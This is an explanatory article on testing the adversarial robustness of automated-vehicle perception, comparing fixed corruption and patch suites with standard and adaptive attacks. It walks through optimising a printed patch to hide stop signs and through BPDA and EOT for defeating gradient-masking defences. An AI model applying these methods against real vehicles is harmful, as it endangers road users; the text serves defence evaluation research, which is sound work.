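# Fixed robustness test suites and adaptive attack evaluation of vehicle perception

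## The systems, the attacks and three kinds of test

Vehicle perception is the part of an automated vehicle's software that turns raw sensor data into a list of the objects around the car, with each object's type, position and motion. Neural networks do most of this work, and deliberate changes to a scene can cause them to make mistakes. A printed pattern on a stop sign can keep the software from reporting the sign. Laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR, the sensor that measures distance with laser light, can make the software report an obstacle on an empty road. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of research on such attacks, covers 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025. In 41 of them, the attacker interferes with the raw sensor input.

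A developer who adds a defence has to show that it works. They can run the system on a stored set of corrupted or patched inputs and count the errors, or they can let attackers study the defended system and build an attack for it. The two methods often give different results because of what the software does with its inputs, what the attacker can change, and what each test holds fixed.

### From sensor data to braking

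A detector (YOLO and Faster R-CNN are two common families) turns a camera image into many candidate boxes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each candidate by its coordinates, an objectness score for whether the box holds any object, and a classification score for each class, such as "person" or "stop sign". The confidence is the objectness score multiplied by the classification score. The software discards every candidate whose confidence falls below a threshold. It then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the more confident of two boxes that overlap too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

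*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence for camera detectors, sets the confidence threshold at 0.3 and the IoU threshold at 0.4. The confidence threshold makes hiding an object feasible, because an attacker only has to push the score below 0.3, not to zero.

A LiDAR sensor emits infrared pulses and records the reflections as a point cloud, a set of points with three coordinates each. A network such as PointPillars then converts the cloud into three-dimensional boxes with scores. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a production-style pipeline in which the same reflections also feed an occupancy grid, a map of free and blocked space used for collision checks. A car that an attacker hides from the LiDAR detector may therefore still appear in the grid.

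Many vehicles combine camera and LiDAR data, and Khan and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. Early fusion projects the LiDAR points onto the camera image and runs one network on the combined data. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and pairs their results, for instance by projecting each LiDAR box into the image and matching it to a camera box when their IoU exceeds a threshold.

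Detections then go to a tracker, which commonly uses a Kalman filter. The filter predicts each object's next position from its motion so far and corrects the prediction with the next detection, so the tracker can keep following an object through a missed frame or two. The planning software uses the tracks to forecast what other road users will do and choose a path, and the controller steers and brakes. An error in a single frame often disappears before it reaches the controller. The central point of *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a second survey with that short title, is that a sensor attack matters only if its effect outlasts fusion and tracking and changes what the vehicle physically does.

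### Where a defence can sit

Zhang and colleagues sort defences by the step at which each one interrupts an error. For cameras and LiDAR, four positions matter most here.

- An **input filter** alters the data before the detector receives it. JPEG compression is a crude example. Local Gradient Smoothing is more selective and damps image regions where pixel values change abruptly, as they do in many patches.
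- A **retrained model** has the defence in its weights. In adversarial training the developer adds attacked images to the training data. This costs no extra time on the road, but Wu and colleagues warn that such a model can overfit to the attacks in its training set.
- A **patch detector** searches the image for a suspicious region and masks it or paints it over before detection.
- A **cross-check** compares sensors or frames. If the camera reports a car and the LiDAR reports empty road, or a tracked sign vanishes from one frame to the next without first shrinking or passing behind something, the software can raise an alarm.

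The position of a defence determines what an attacker has to get past. Wu and colleagues found that patches with smooth textures get past Local Gradient Smoothing because they contain few of the abrupt changes it damps. If a system cross-checks its sensors, hiding an object from the camera alone may no longer be enough. How much more an attacker must do is poorly known, because only 4 of the 59 object-detection and localisation attacks that Zhang and colleagues tabulated had been tested on a system with sensor fusion.

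Every test evaluates the defended system, which is the perception model plus every filter, detector, tracker and cross-check the developer relies on. An attack that hides a sign from the perception model alone may not hide it once the filter and tracker are running.

### A patch on a stop sign

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern, confined to one region of a scene, that an attacker has optimised to make a perception model err. Wu and colleagues write the patched image as

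$$X_{adv} = M \odot A(P) + (1 - M) \odot X$$

Here $X$ is the clean image and $P$ is the patch. The transformation $A$ scales, rotates and places the patch as the camera would record it. The mask $M$ equals 1 at pixels that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula replaces the covered pixels of the image with the transformed patch.

To choose the colours in $P$, the attacker minimises a hiding loss:

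$$L_{hide} = \alpha_{conf} \cdot L_{conf} + L_{colors}$$

$L_{conf}$ is small when the detector's confidence in the target is low, $L_{colors}$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce or that look unnatural, and $\alpha_{conf}$ sets the balance between them. Many attacks use the highest objectness score among the candidate boxes as $L_{conf}$. According to Cao and colleagues, this worked best of the three score-based losses tested for the early attack AdvPatch.

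To hide stop signs from a detector, an attacker starts with an arbitrary pattern and a collection of photographs of stop signs, pastes the pattern onto the sign in each photograph with the formula above, and runs the detector. Suppose that the sign in a clean photograph has objectness 0.9 and classification score 0.95 (made-up values). Its confidence is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, well above the threshold of 0.3. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction of change at each patch pixel that would lower the sign's score fastest, and shifts the colours slightly in that direction. After many rounds, the objectness might be 0.2. If the classification score is unchanged, the confidence is then 0.19, so the software discards the box and doesn't report the stop sign.

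A patch that works on one photograph could easily fail on the next, so the attacker repeats this over many sizes, positions and lighting conditions and minimises the average loss. This averaging is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The attacker then prints the patch and sticks it on a real sign.

Wu and colleagues did this on a private road, using a patch from an earlier attack called SysAdv and driving a camera towards the sign from 20 metres away. They report the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of frames in which the attack succeeded. Against the undefended detector, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres because the camera could not capture enough of the pattern. The ASR rose to 0.78 between 12 and 8 metres and to 1.00 between 8 and 4 metres, then fell to 0.46 at the closest range, which the patch's optimisation had rarely covered.

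An attack that succeeds at some distances may still not make the car run the sign. In the same paper's driving simulation, the vehicle begins to stop once it has detected the sign in three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive. Under such a rule, a few good detections at 15 metres could be enough to start the braking, and an ASR of 1.00 at 6 metres would then come too late to prevent it.

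### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

All of these numbers depend on assumptions about the attacker. A threat model states those assumptions, which cover the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, physical means and effort. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could defeat any detector by covering the stop sign completely. An attack refutes a claim only if it stays within the stated threat model. If a developer claims robustness to patches that cover up to a tenth of a sign, a successful attack with a patch that covers half of it may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

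Studies differ on what counts as a successful attack. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places the box badly. Cao and colleagues object to including badly placed boxes, because a box around only the upper half of a pedestrian may overlap too little with the true outline to count as correct, yet a car would still brake for it. They use a stricter measure, which counts a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true one. The same patch on the same detector can score very differently under the two definitions.

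Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has its design and weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has neither, and either sends inputs to the system and observes the outputs, or optimises a patch on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers. Cao and colleagues take the second approach, using a single substitute detector and low-resolution training photographs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

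Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to grant the attacker. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. They assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and that only something small and replaceable, such as a key, stays secret. Random numbers that the vehicle draws anew for each frame meet this condition, but a fixed secret filter does not, because it may leak or an attacker may work it out from outputs. But Zhang and colleagues point out that real attackers rarely know a victim's exact sensors, algorithms or state, and that black-box attacks are usually weaker. Carlini and colleagues also concede that few people have a financial motive to make self-driving cars crash.

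A system that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a black-box attacker with the same means, but the reverse does not hold, so a white-box test supports the broader claim. A developer may still limit the claim to black-box robustness, provided the threat model says so.

### Three kinds of test

The tests in use differ in how far the inputs depend on the system under test.

The maker of a **fixed test suite** chooses and stores all the inputs in advance, then gives every system the same ones. The inputs may contain common corruptions, such as fog, blur or lost LiDAR points, or patches optimised against a different model. Only the system changes from one run to the next, so results are easy to repeat and compare.

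A test that is called an "attack" in a paper can in effect be a fixed suite. In their main comparison, Wu and colleagues optimised patches against the undefended detector and then tested each defence on those patches. An attack algorithm produced the patches, but it did not adapt them to the defences.

Stored samples work well for measuring average performance under ordinary conditions, but not for finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attacker does not choose inputs at random and may go straight to the one that fails.

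**Standard attacks** fix the procedure and let the inputs vary. The evaluator picks a published algorithm and runs it unchanged on each system, and the algorithm computes new inputs from that system's responses. Projected gradient descent is the classic case. It starts from an input $x_0$ and repeats

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{normalize}(\nabla L(x_i, y))\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $L$ is a loss that grows as the model errs, $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj pulls the result back inside the limits of the threat model. AutoAttack, a widely used package, runs several different attacks in sequence so that the outcome hangs less on any one of them.

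The weakness is that the loss, step size and number of steps are all based on experience with earlier defences. If a new defence makes the gradient useless, the algorithm finds no successful attack, even though inputs that fool the system may still exist.

**Adaptive attacks** fix only the threat model. Once the defence is fully specified, the attacker studies it and chooses the loss, the algorithm and the inputs. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues read the paper and source code, guess why the original evaluation might have missed something, then write and optimise a loss that targets the suspected weak part. If the attack fails, they revise the guess. Adaptive attackers can also use techniques such as BPDA and EOT to get around a useless gradient.

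They applied the routine to thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one. The developers of almost all these defences had already done their own adaptive evaluations. But they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking what the new defence required, which in practice made it a standard attack rather than an adaptive one.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) challenges Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. It presents a tool that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts of earlier attacks. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial inputs than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. Automation can therefore do some of the tuning, but the tool recombines known parts, and a defence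 built on a new idea may need a part that nobody has written yet.

### One success refutes, one failure does not confirm

All three tests share an asymmetry, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, put plainly: an attacker needs one way through, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. In symbols, let $S$ be the set of patches that the threat model allows and $R(P)$ the ASR of patch $P$ on the defended system. A claim of robustness is about the worst case, $\max_{P \in S} R(P)$. A test measures $R(P)$ for the patches that somebody tried, and for each of those

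$$R(P) \le \max_{P' \in S} R(P')$$

Every measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case. A high ASR refutes the robustness claim whichever kind of test produced it, even one that uses a stored image. A low ASR is equally consistent with a robust system and a weak attack. Only a mathematical proof can establish an upper bound, and only for the attacks it covers.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the AdROD results. The defence generates a new set of randomly varied detectors for each frame. Stop-sign patches optimised only against the undefended detector reached an ASR of 0.195 on the defended system. Wu and colleagues then let the attacker use the generator to produce sample detectors and optimise a patch against them. The ASR rose to 0.257 with two samples but fell to 0.153 with ten.

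But an attacker who holds the generator could still have used the old patch and scored 0.195, so 0.153 cannot be the most that this attacker can achieve. The ten-sample patch was also much weaker against the undefended detector, where the ASR dropped from 0.728 to 0.222. Wu and colleagues explain that one patch can hardly hide a sign from so many different detectors at once, and they count this as a strength of the defence. They may be right, but the same figures would also result if a good patch exists and the optimiser failed to find it.

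## How fixed test suites are built and what a pass on them shows

The AdROD results did not show whether the search had missed an effective patch. An evaluator using a fixed test suite does no search, so what the error count means depends on how the suite's makers chose its inputs.

### Corruption suites

Many of these suites follow ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially degraded photographs for testing image classifiers. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to detectors. Its Robust Detection Benchmark starts from the ordinary test images of PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. A program applies 15 corruptions to every image at five severities, producing 75 degraded copies of each. The corruptions are types of noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and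 digital damage (such as JPEG compression). The labels stay the same because corruptions such as fog don't move the objects in the image.

The evaluator then computes three numbers. Clean performance, $P_{clean}$, is the detector's average precision (AP) on the untouched images. AP summarises accuracy over all confidence thresholds, and higher is better. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the AP over all 75 combinations of corruption $c$ and severity $s$, and relative performance (rPC) divides that average by the clean score:

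$$mPC = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s} \qquad\qquad rPC = \frac{mPC}{P_{clean}}$$

A standard Faster R-CNN scores 80.5 on clean PASCAL images and averages 48.6 on corrupted ones, so it keeps 60.4% of its clean performance, a ratio called rPC. On Cityscapes, where many objects are small, the same kind of detector keeps only 33.4%.

rPC can mislead on its own. Michaelis and colleagues retrained the PASCAL detector on photographs that they had repainted in the textures of random paintings, and its rPC rose to 73.5%. But its clean score had dropped to 68.0, and its mPC was only 50.0. A detector trained on both the repainted and the original photographs had a lower rPC, 69.9%, and was better in fog, in noise and on a clear day alike, with an average mPC of 56.2 and a clean score of 80.4. This is presumably why the benchmark ranks models by mPC and asks for all three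 numbers.

Michaelis and colleagues think the scores carry over to real weather, but their evidence is limited. They trained a detector on clear-weather images from BDD100k, a set of real driving videos, and tested it on images labelled "rainy". AP fell from 27.8 to 27.6, but they note that many of these images show a wet road and no falling rain. Snow and night were harder, and the mixed training raised AP there by about one point or less. The largest gains came on Foggy Cityscapes, where the fog is simulated.

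LiDAR corruptions have to act on points instead of pixels. In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied 25 corruptions at six severities to 7,481 scenes, which makes 1,122,150 test examples. The corruptions include rain and fog, dead laser beams, and changes to single objects, such as a car whose dark paint returns fewer points. Eight detectors lost 11.01% of their accuracy on average. Li and colleagues call the set representative but say it does not cover every corruption.

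Most papers on camera–LiDAR fusion now use KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, suites made from the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes. The review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the 27 corruptions that Dong and colleagues designed for them. Four are weather effects, ten are sensor faults, three come from motion, eight alter individual objects, and two misalign the camera and LiDAR in space or time. The summary score is again an average over corruptions and five severities, and the relative corruption error is the share of clean AP that the detector loses, or 1 − rPC. Song, Liu and colleagues warn against comparing these averages between different kinds of detector. A LiDAR-only model is not tested on camera noise, so its average covers a different set of corruptions.

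Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report scores for RoboDistill, a fusion detector, in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*. The figures below are for its largest version, averaged over the five severities.

| Condition | KITTI-C (AP for cars) | nuScenes-C (mean AP over classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.11 | 70.52 |
| Snow | 85.50 | 69.00 |
| Fog | 85.82 | 68.00 |
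| Camera and LiDAR misaligned in space | 75.43 | 68.21 |
| Object shape sheared | 61.32 | 64.10 |
| Moving object | 53.22 | 58.94 |

Simulated snow lowers this detector's score by less than three points on either suite, while moving objects lower it by 35 points on KITTI-C. Its worst result on nuScenes-C is 47.34, when the LiDAR loses part of its field of view. An average over all 27 corruptions would hide these differences, and testing on fewer corruptions can hide them too. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses only rain, fog and strong sunlight. This is reasonable for a method that repairs weather damage, but a reader who sees "evaluated on KITTI-C" could easily assume that the method was tested on the whole suite.

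The severity levels of KITTI-C and nuScenes-C do not correspond to physical units, so nobody can translate "fog, level 3" into metres of visibility. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a smaller suite built on nuScenes, has ten corruptions at three levels each. Its fog levels, by contrast, correspond to visibility of roughly 300, 150 and 50 metres, and its beam-loss levels leave 16, 8 and 4 of the original 32 LiDAR beams. The team tested five fusion detectors. SparseFusion had the best clean score (71.02 mean AP against 70.28 for CMT), but CMT kept the largest share of its performance under corruption. One reason the team gives is that CMT's developers had trained it with camera or LiDAR data missing at random.

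### Patch suites

Makers can build a corruption suite without choosing a particular model, but someone has to optimise each patch in a patch suite against some detector or classifier, and the patches depend on that choice.

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) optimised 60 patches, one for each combination of ten object categories, two shapes and three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet). They used EOT with all rotations and a range of sizes. They printed the patches about ten inches wide, and 20 volunteers took 1,011 photos of them in public places with their phones. The patches are meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. Good results on APRICOT are therefore not direct evidence that a defence works against a patch that hides a stop sign.

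Before printing the patches, Braunegg and colleagues pasted them digitally into COCO images. Half of the Faster R-CNN patches made Faster R-CNN detect the intended false object. In photographs of the printed patches, the rate fell to 17%. For RetinaNet patches tested on RetinaNet, it fell from 39% to 3%. Printing and lighting account for some of the drop, and size probably does too, because the digital patches filled 5–25% of the image and the photographed ones typically filled about 2%.

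These low rates make APRICOT easy to pass. Over all 60 patches, the photographs made SSD report the intended object 2% of the time, so a developer could truthfully call that detector "98% resistant to APRICOT" even though it had no defence. SSD falsely detected an object of any kind more often, 17% of the time, so the result also depends on which of the two events the evaluator counts. Braunegg and colleagues note that they could not measure the viewing angle and relied on annotators' estimates, which put only 1.5% of the photographs at a steep angle. They also say that defences trained on known patches may not generalise to new attacks.

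Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, tried to make stored patches less dependent on one model by optimising each patch against three image classifiers at once (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet):

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim T}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{20} L(x_j \oplus A\delta,\; y_t;\; \theta_m)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $A$ is a random rotation and shift, $x_j$ is one of 20 training images, $y_t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $\theta_m$ is the weights of classifier $m$. The symbol $\oplus$ means pasting the patch onto the image. The loss $L$ is small when the classifier outputs $y_t$. The suite's 50,000 images were made by pasting each of ten such patches onto 5,000 photographs.

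Pintor and colleagues ran the suite on 127 classifiers. The patches fooled the three source models most often and other ordinary models less often. Adversarially trained models almost never gave the attacker's chosen label, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of ordinary models because the patches still caused other mistakes. Whether these models pass therefore depends on the measure. The suite tests classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, and its target labels include "banana" and "soap dispenser", so a vehicle developer can learn little from it about missed pedestrians. Pintor and colleagues call the evaluation approximate and a quick first step. They think that properly assessing a model requires patches generated against it.

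*REAP*, by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, partly does this by storing the scenes but not the patches. They collected 14,651 real traffic signs from street photographs and worked out how a patch would look on each one. Four reference points on the sign determine the patch's perspective. For lighting, the program replaces each patch colour $P$ with $\alpha P + \beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ match the sign's contrast and brightness. Both steps are differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients through them and make a new patch for each detector. The benchmark combines a fixed set of scenes with a standard attack.

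Hingun and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN with patches made for it and with patches from other sources. Each patch had to work on all signs of one class, and the ASR was the share of previously detected signs that the detector then missed or mislabelled. Patches optimised on synthetic signs reached 2.7%, patches from an ordinary YOLOF detector 3.2%, and patches made for the target itself 5.1%. The rate rose to 16.0% under a threat model that gives the attacker more freedom, with a separate patch for each sign. A suite of stored synthetic patches would have made this detector look more robust than it was, because their ASR was about half that of the patches made for it.

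In an exception to this ordering, patches made for an adversarially trained YOLOF reached 7.0% on the same target, more than the 5.1% reached by patches made for the target itself. As with AdROD's ten-sample patch, the figure for the tailored attack is not the worst case. Hingun and colleagues call the type of attack that gave the 16.0% figure an upper bound for all their threat models, but it is only the strongest attack they ran.

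Simplified scenes can also make an attack look stronger than it is on real signs. With the smallest patch, about ten inches square, the attack success rate (ASR) on an ordinary Faster R-CNN was 73.1% when the sign was a clean synthetic image on a random background, and 39.2% on real signs. The ranking of sign types also changed, so no simple correction factor would fix the synthetic results. Lighting mattered most, and leaving out the lighting step raised the ASR by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

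From these results, Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches on road signs are a smaller threat than earlier work suggested and that adversarial training may be enough to stop them. They hold this conclusion tentatively and ask for more research because the result surprised them. They limited the attacker to 5 images per sign type in the main benchmark and 50 in a simpler version, and say a real attacker might benefit from more.

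### What a pass licenses

Suppose a system passes every test in a suite. A short calculation gives the strongest conclusion that follows from the count alone.

Let $p$ be the unknown failure rate on some population of inputs, and let the evaluator draw $n$ inputs from that population at random and independently. The chance that all of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, a run without failures would be very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

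$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Zero failures in 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate (0.99% without the approximation). Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

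The formula assumes independent trials, but the trials in a test suite are rarely independent. *Segment and Complete* (2021) used *APRICOT*'s test set, which has 873 photographs but only 54 different patches, to test a defence that finds and removes patches. If a defence caught the patch in all 873 photographs, the bound based on photographs would be 3/873, or 0.34%. But a defence that catches a patch in one photograph will probably catch it in the next, so it is safer to count patches, which gives 3/54, or 5.6%. Even that bound is optimistic, because one algorithm made all 54 patches. Corruption suites have the same problem on a larger scale, because 75 degraded copies of one street scene are far from independent.

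The bound also applies only to inputs sampled the same way as the suite's. The Robust Detection Benchmark gives snow and JPEG compression equal weight, which doesn't match the weather in any real city. If a developer reweighted the results by how often each condition occurs on the vehicle's routes, the calculation would describe ordinary driving reasonably well.

Reweighting cannot account for an attacker, who does not draw inputs at random. If a system fails on 0.5% of suite-like inputs, which is within the 1% bound, an attacker who learns which inputs those are can present only them and raise the failure rate to 100%. The attacker can also use inputs from outside the population the suite represents. An *ImageNet-Patch* patch has 50 × 50 pixels with three colour values each, so an attacker can choose 7,500 values, and the suite contains ten of the possible patches.

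Passing a fixed test suite supports the claim that the tested version of the system fails less than a stated percentage of the time on inputs produced the same way as the suite's. A claim about how the system performs against attackers needs a further argument linking it to the test result.

### Does robustness to corruption carry over to attacks?

A model hardened against fog and noise does not necessarily resist patches. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor and colleagues tested three classifiers trained specifically to withstand common corruptions. All three did well on clean images. On patched images, their accuracy fell by a modest to severe amount, and the patches produced the attacker's label only slightly less often than on ordinary models. Pintor and colleagues report the same pattern across all 127 models they analyzed.

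This is evidence against relying on corruption scores, and it is stronger because the attack was weak. Nobody had optimised the patches against these three models, but they still caused severe drops in some cases. The experiment covers only image classifiers and one kind of patch, so training on noise might still help against other attacks, such as very small changes spread over a whole image.

Corruption scores can also be expected to predict little about robustness to attacks, because a corruption score is an average and an attack searches for the worst case. Pintor and colleagues also pasted random patches of the same size onto the images, and the remaining accuracy was close to a linear function of clean accuracy, so the random patches added little information beyond a model's clean score. The size of a change is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Michaelis and colleagues found that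 corruptions that altered the pixels more tended, weakly, to do less harm. Fog, for example, changes every pixel but preserves local structure, while impulse noise changes few pixels and is very damaging.

A pass is weaker evidence of robustness when developers know the suite in advance. Michaelis and colleagues ask developers not to train on any of the 15 corruptions, and they supply four others for tuning. They cite earlier work in which networks trained on one type of distortion did not improve on others. RoboDistill's developers instead pretrained its image encoder, a version of the general-purpose Segment Anything Model, on driving images to which they had applied the corruption types from their test benchmark. AP in KITTI-C rain was 56.76 with the original encoder and 86.81 with the pretrained one.

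It is unclear how much of this 30-point gain comes from training on the corruptions, because the new encoder was also trained on many more driving images. But the two versions appear to score only about one point apart on clean KITTI data (86.99 and 88.11), which suggests that much of the gain came from training on the corruptions. Training on simulated rain is a sensible way to prepare a car to drive in rain, but it means that the KITTI-C score no longer measures how the detector handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. The paper nevertheless describes the KITTI-C corruptions as out-of-distribution.

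Developers can tune a detector to patches in the same way, for example by retraining it on the APDE patch dataset. Hingun and colleagues adversarially trained a DINO detector that missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of signs with a small patch. They suspect that the model had overfitted to certain patches, as if a patch had become a cue that a sign was there. On a suite of similar patches, this detector would score better under attack than in ordinary traffic.

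### What fixed suites are good for

Fixed suites are still useful for the work they were designed for. Bad weather and dirty sensors are far more common than attackers, and a detector that loses two thirds of its performance in simulated fog and noise has a problem even if no one attacks it.

The main advantage of a fixed test suite is repeatability. Hingun and colleagues point out that papers on physical patches use different printers, distances and lighting, so readers cannot compare their results. With stored images, an evaluator can compare two products, or two versions of one product, just by keeping settings such as the confidence threshold constant. A developer who changes the tracker or retrains the detector can rerun the suite overnight and look at the inputs that passed before and now fail. If an attack produced new inputs on every run, the developer would struggle to tell whether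 the system or the attack had changed.

Stored inputs also save computation. Each *ImageNet-Patch* patch took 5,000 rounds of optimisation against three networks, which an evaluator who downloads the suite doesn't have to repeat. Because every model receives the same corruptions, comparing their results can also reveal a cause that engineers can address. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that TransFusion's performance dropped unusually sharply when they corrupted the LiDAR data, and traced this to a design in which the LiDAR points alone determine where the detector first looks for objects.

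A stored patch is a reasonable first test even for claims about attackers. If a patch made years ago for a different detector gets past a new defence within its threat model, the developer has refuted the claim just by running the images. An adaptive attack takes more work and can wait until the defence withstands the stored patch.

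## How defences passed tests by breaking the attacker's gradients

When a defence withstands the stored patches, the usual next step is a standard attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD). Many published defences also passed this harder test, then failed when other researchers attacked them more carefully. Often the inputs that fool the model still existed, but the defence had disrupted the gradient that the attack follows to find them.

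Researchers did most of this work on image classifiers, using small changes spread over the whole image instead of patches. But defences for vehicle cameras use some of the same filters, such as JPEG compression, and a detector's gradient can fail in the same ways.

### What an attack needs from a gradient

A patch in *ImageNet-Patch* has 7,500 values. An attacker without a gradient could change each value slightly in turn and rerun the model to see the effect, but a single step of the attack would then take 7,500 runs. Backpropagation computes the gradient for all 7,500 values in one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is fast enough to repeat for hundreds of steps.

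Each slope describes the loss only very close to the current image. PGD works if the gradient exists and a step of practical size along it usually raises the loss. Athalye and colleagues call gradients "obfuscated" when a defence's design prevents this. In the defences they studied, the gradient was missing or wrong, changed at random from run to run, or was too small or too large to use.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

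Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because some part of the defence has no slope to compute. A filter that rounds pixel values is a simple example. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, that the filter $g$ rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25, and that an imaginary detector takes just two rounded pixels, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and computes its confidence in a stop sign as

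$$f(u_1, u_2) = 0.3 + 0.6\,u_1 - 0.4\,u_2$$

The attacker's two pixels start at 0.50 and 0.55. The filter turns both into 0.50, so the confidence is 0.40, above the threshold of 0.3. Ordinary PGD uses the gradient, which measures how the confidence responds to small changes in the pixels. Raising the first pixel from 0.50 to 0.501 doesn't change the confidence, because the filter still outputs 0.50. The filtered system's gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the few values where the output jumps. PGD therefore never moves the pixels, and the evaluator records a failed attack.

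Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around this. The filter's output is close to its input, $g(x) \approx x$, so the attacker treats the filter's slope as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the real filter forwards, computes the detector's gradient at the filtered image, and applies that gradient to the unfiltered image as if the filter were the identity function. In the example, the gradient is (0.6, −0.4), so the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by 0.05 per step.

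| Step | Attacker's pixels | After the filter | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.45, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.65 | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.70 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.15 |

The first step does not change the confidence, but after the third step the software discards the box. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is only roughly right.

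Athalye and colleagues tested a seemingly simpler attack on two defences, using the smooth substitute in both directions and leaving out the filter. It was completely ineffective against one and many times less effective than BPDA against the other.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function to break bit-depth reduction, which is a form of rounding, and JPEG compression. These were two of five filters that one team had proposed for ImageNet photographs. That team's best filters had kept accuracy above 60% under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy with the strongest filter to 0%, and the classifier gave every attacked image the label they had chosen.

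The substitute can be any smooth function that resembles the part it replaces. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from the 50% the developers had reported to 0%.

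A gradient can also exist but point in the wrong direction. One detector of adversarial images computes how far an input lies from its nearest neighbours among clean images, a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Its developers tried an adaptive attack that used gradients to lower this score, but it never succeeded. The gradient gives the best direction relative to the current neighbours, but the neighbours change as the image moves. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and optimised images that the classifier would mislabel with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as clean, compared with 98% of untouched images. An attack tailored to a defence can therefore be weaker than one that ignores it, so an evaluator should probably run both.

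### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defences transform the input at random or switch off random parts of the network. The gradient from one run may then be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which patch makers use to average over sizes and lighting, also works here if the attacker averages over the defence's own random choices. For a random transformation $t$ drawn from a distribution $T$,

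$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so for each step the attacker runs the defended model $n$ times with new random draws and averages the $n$ gradients.

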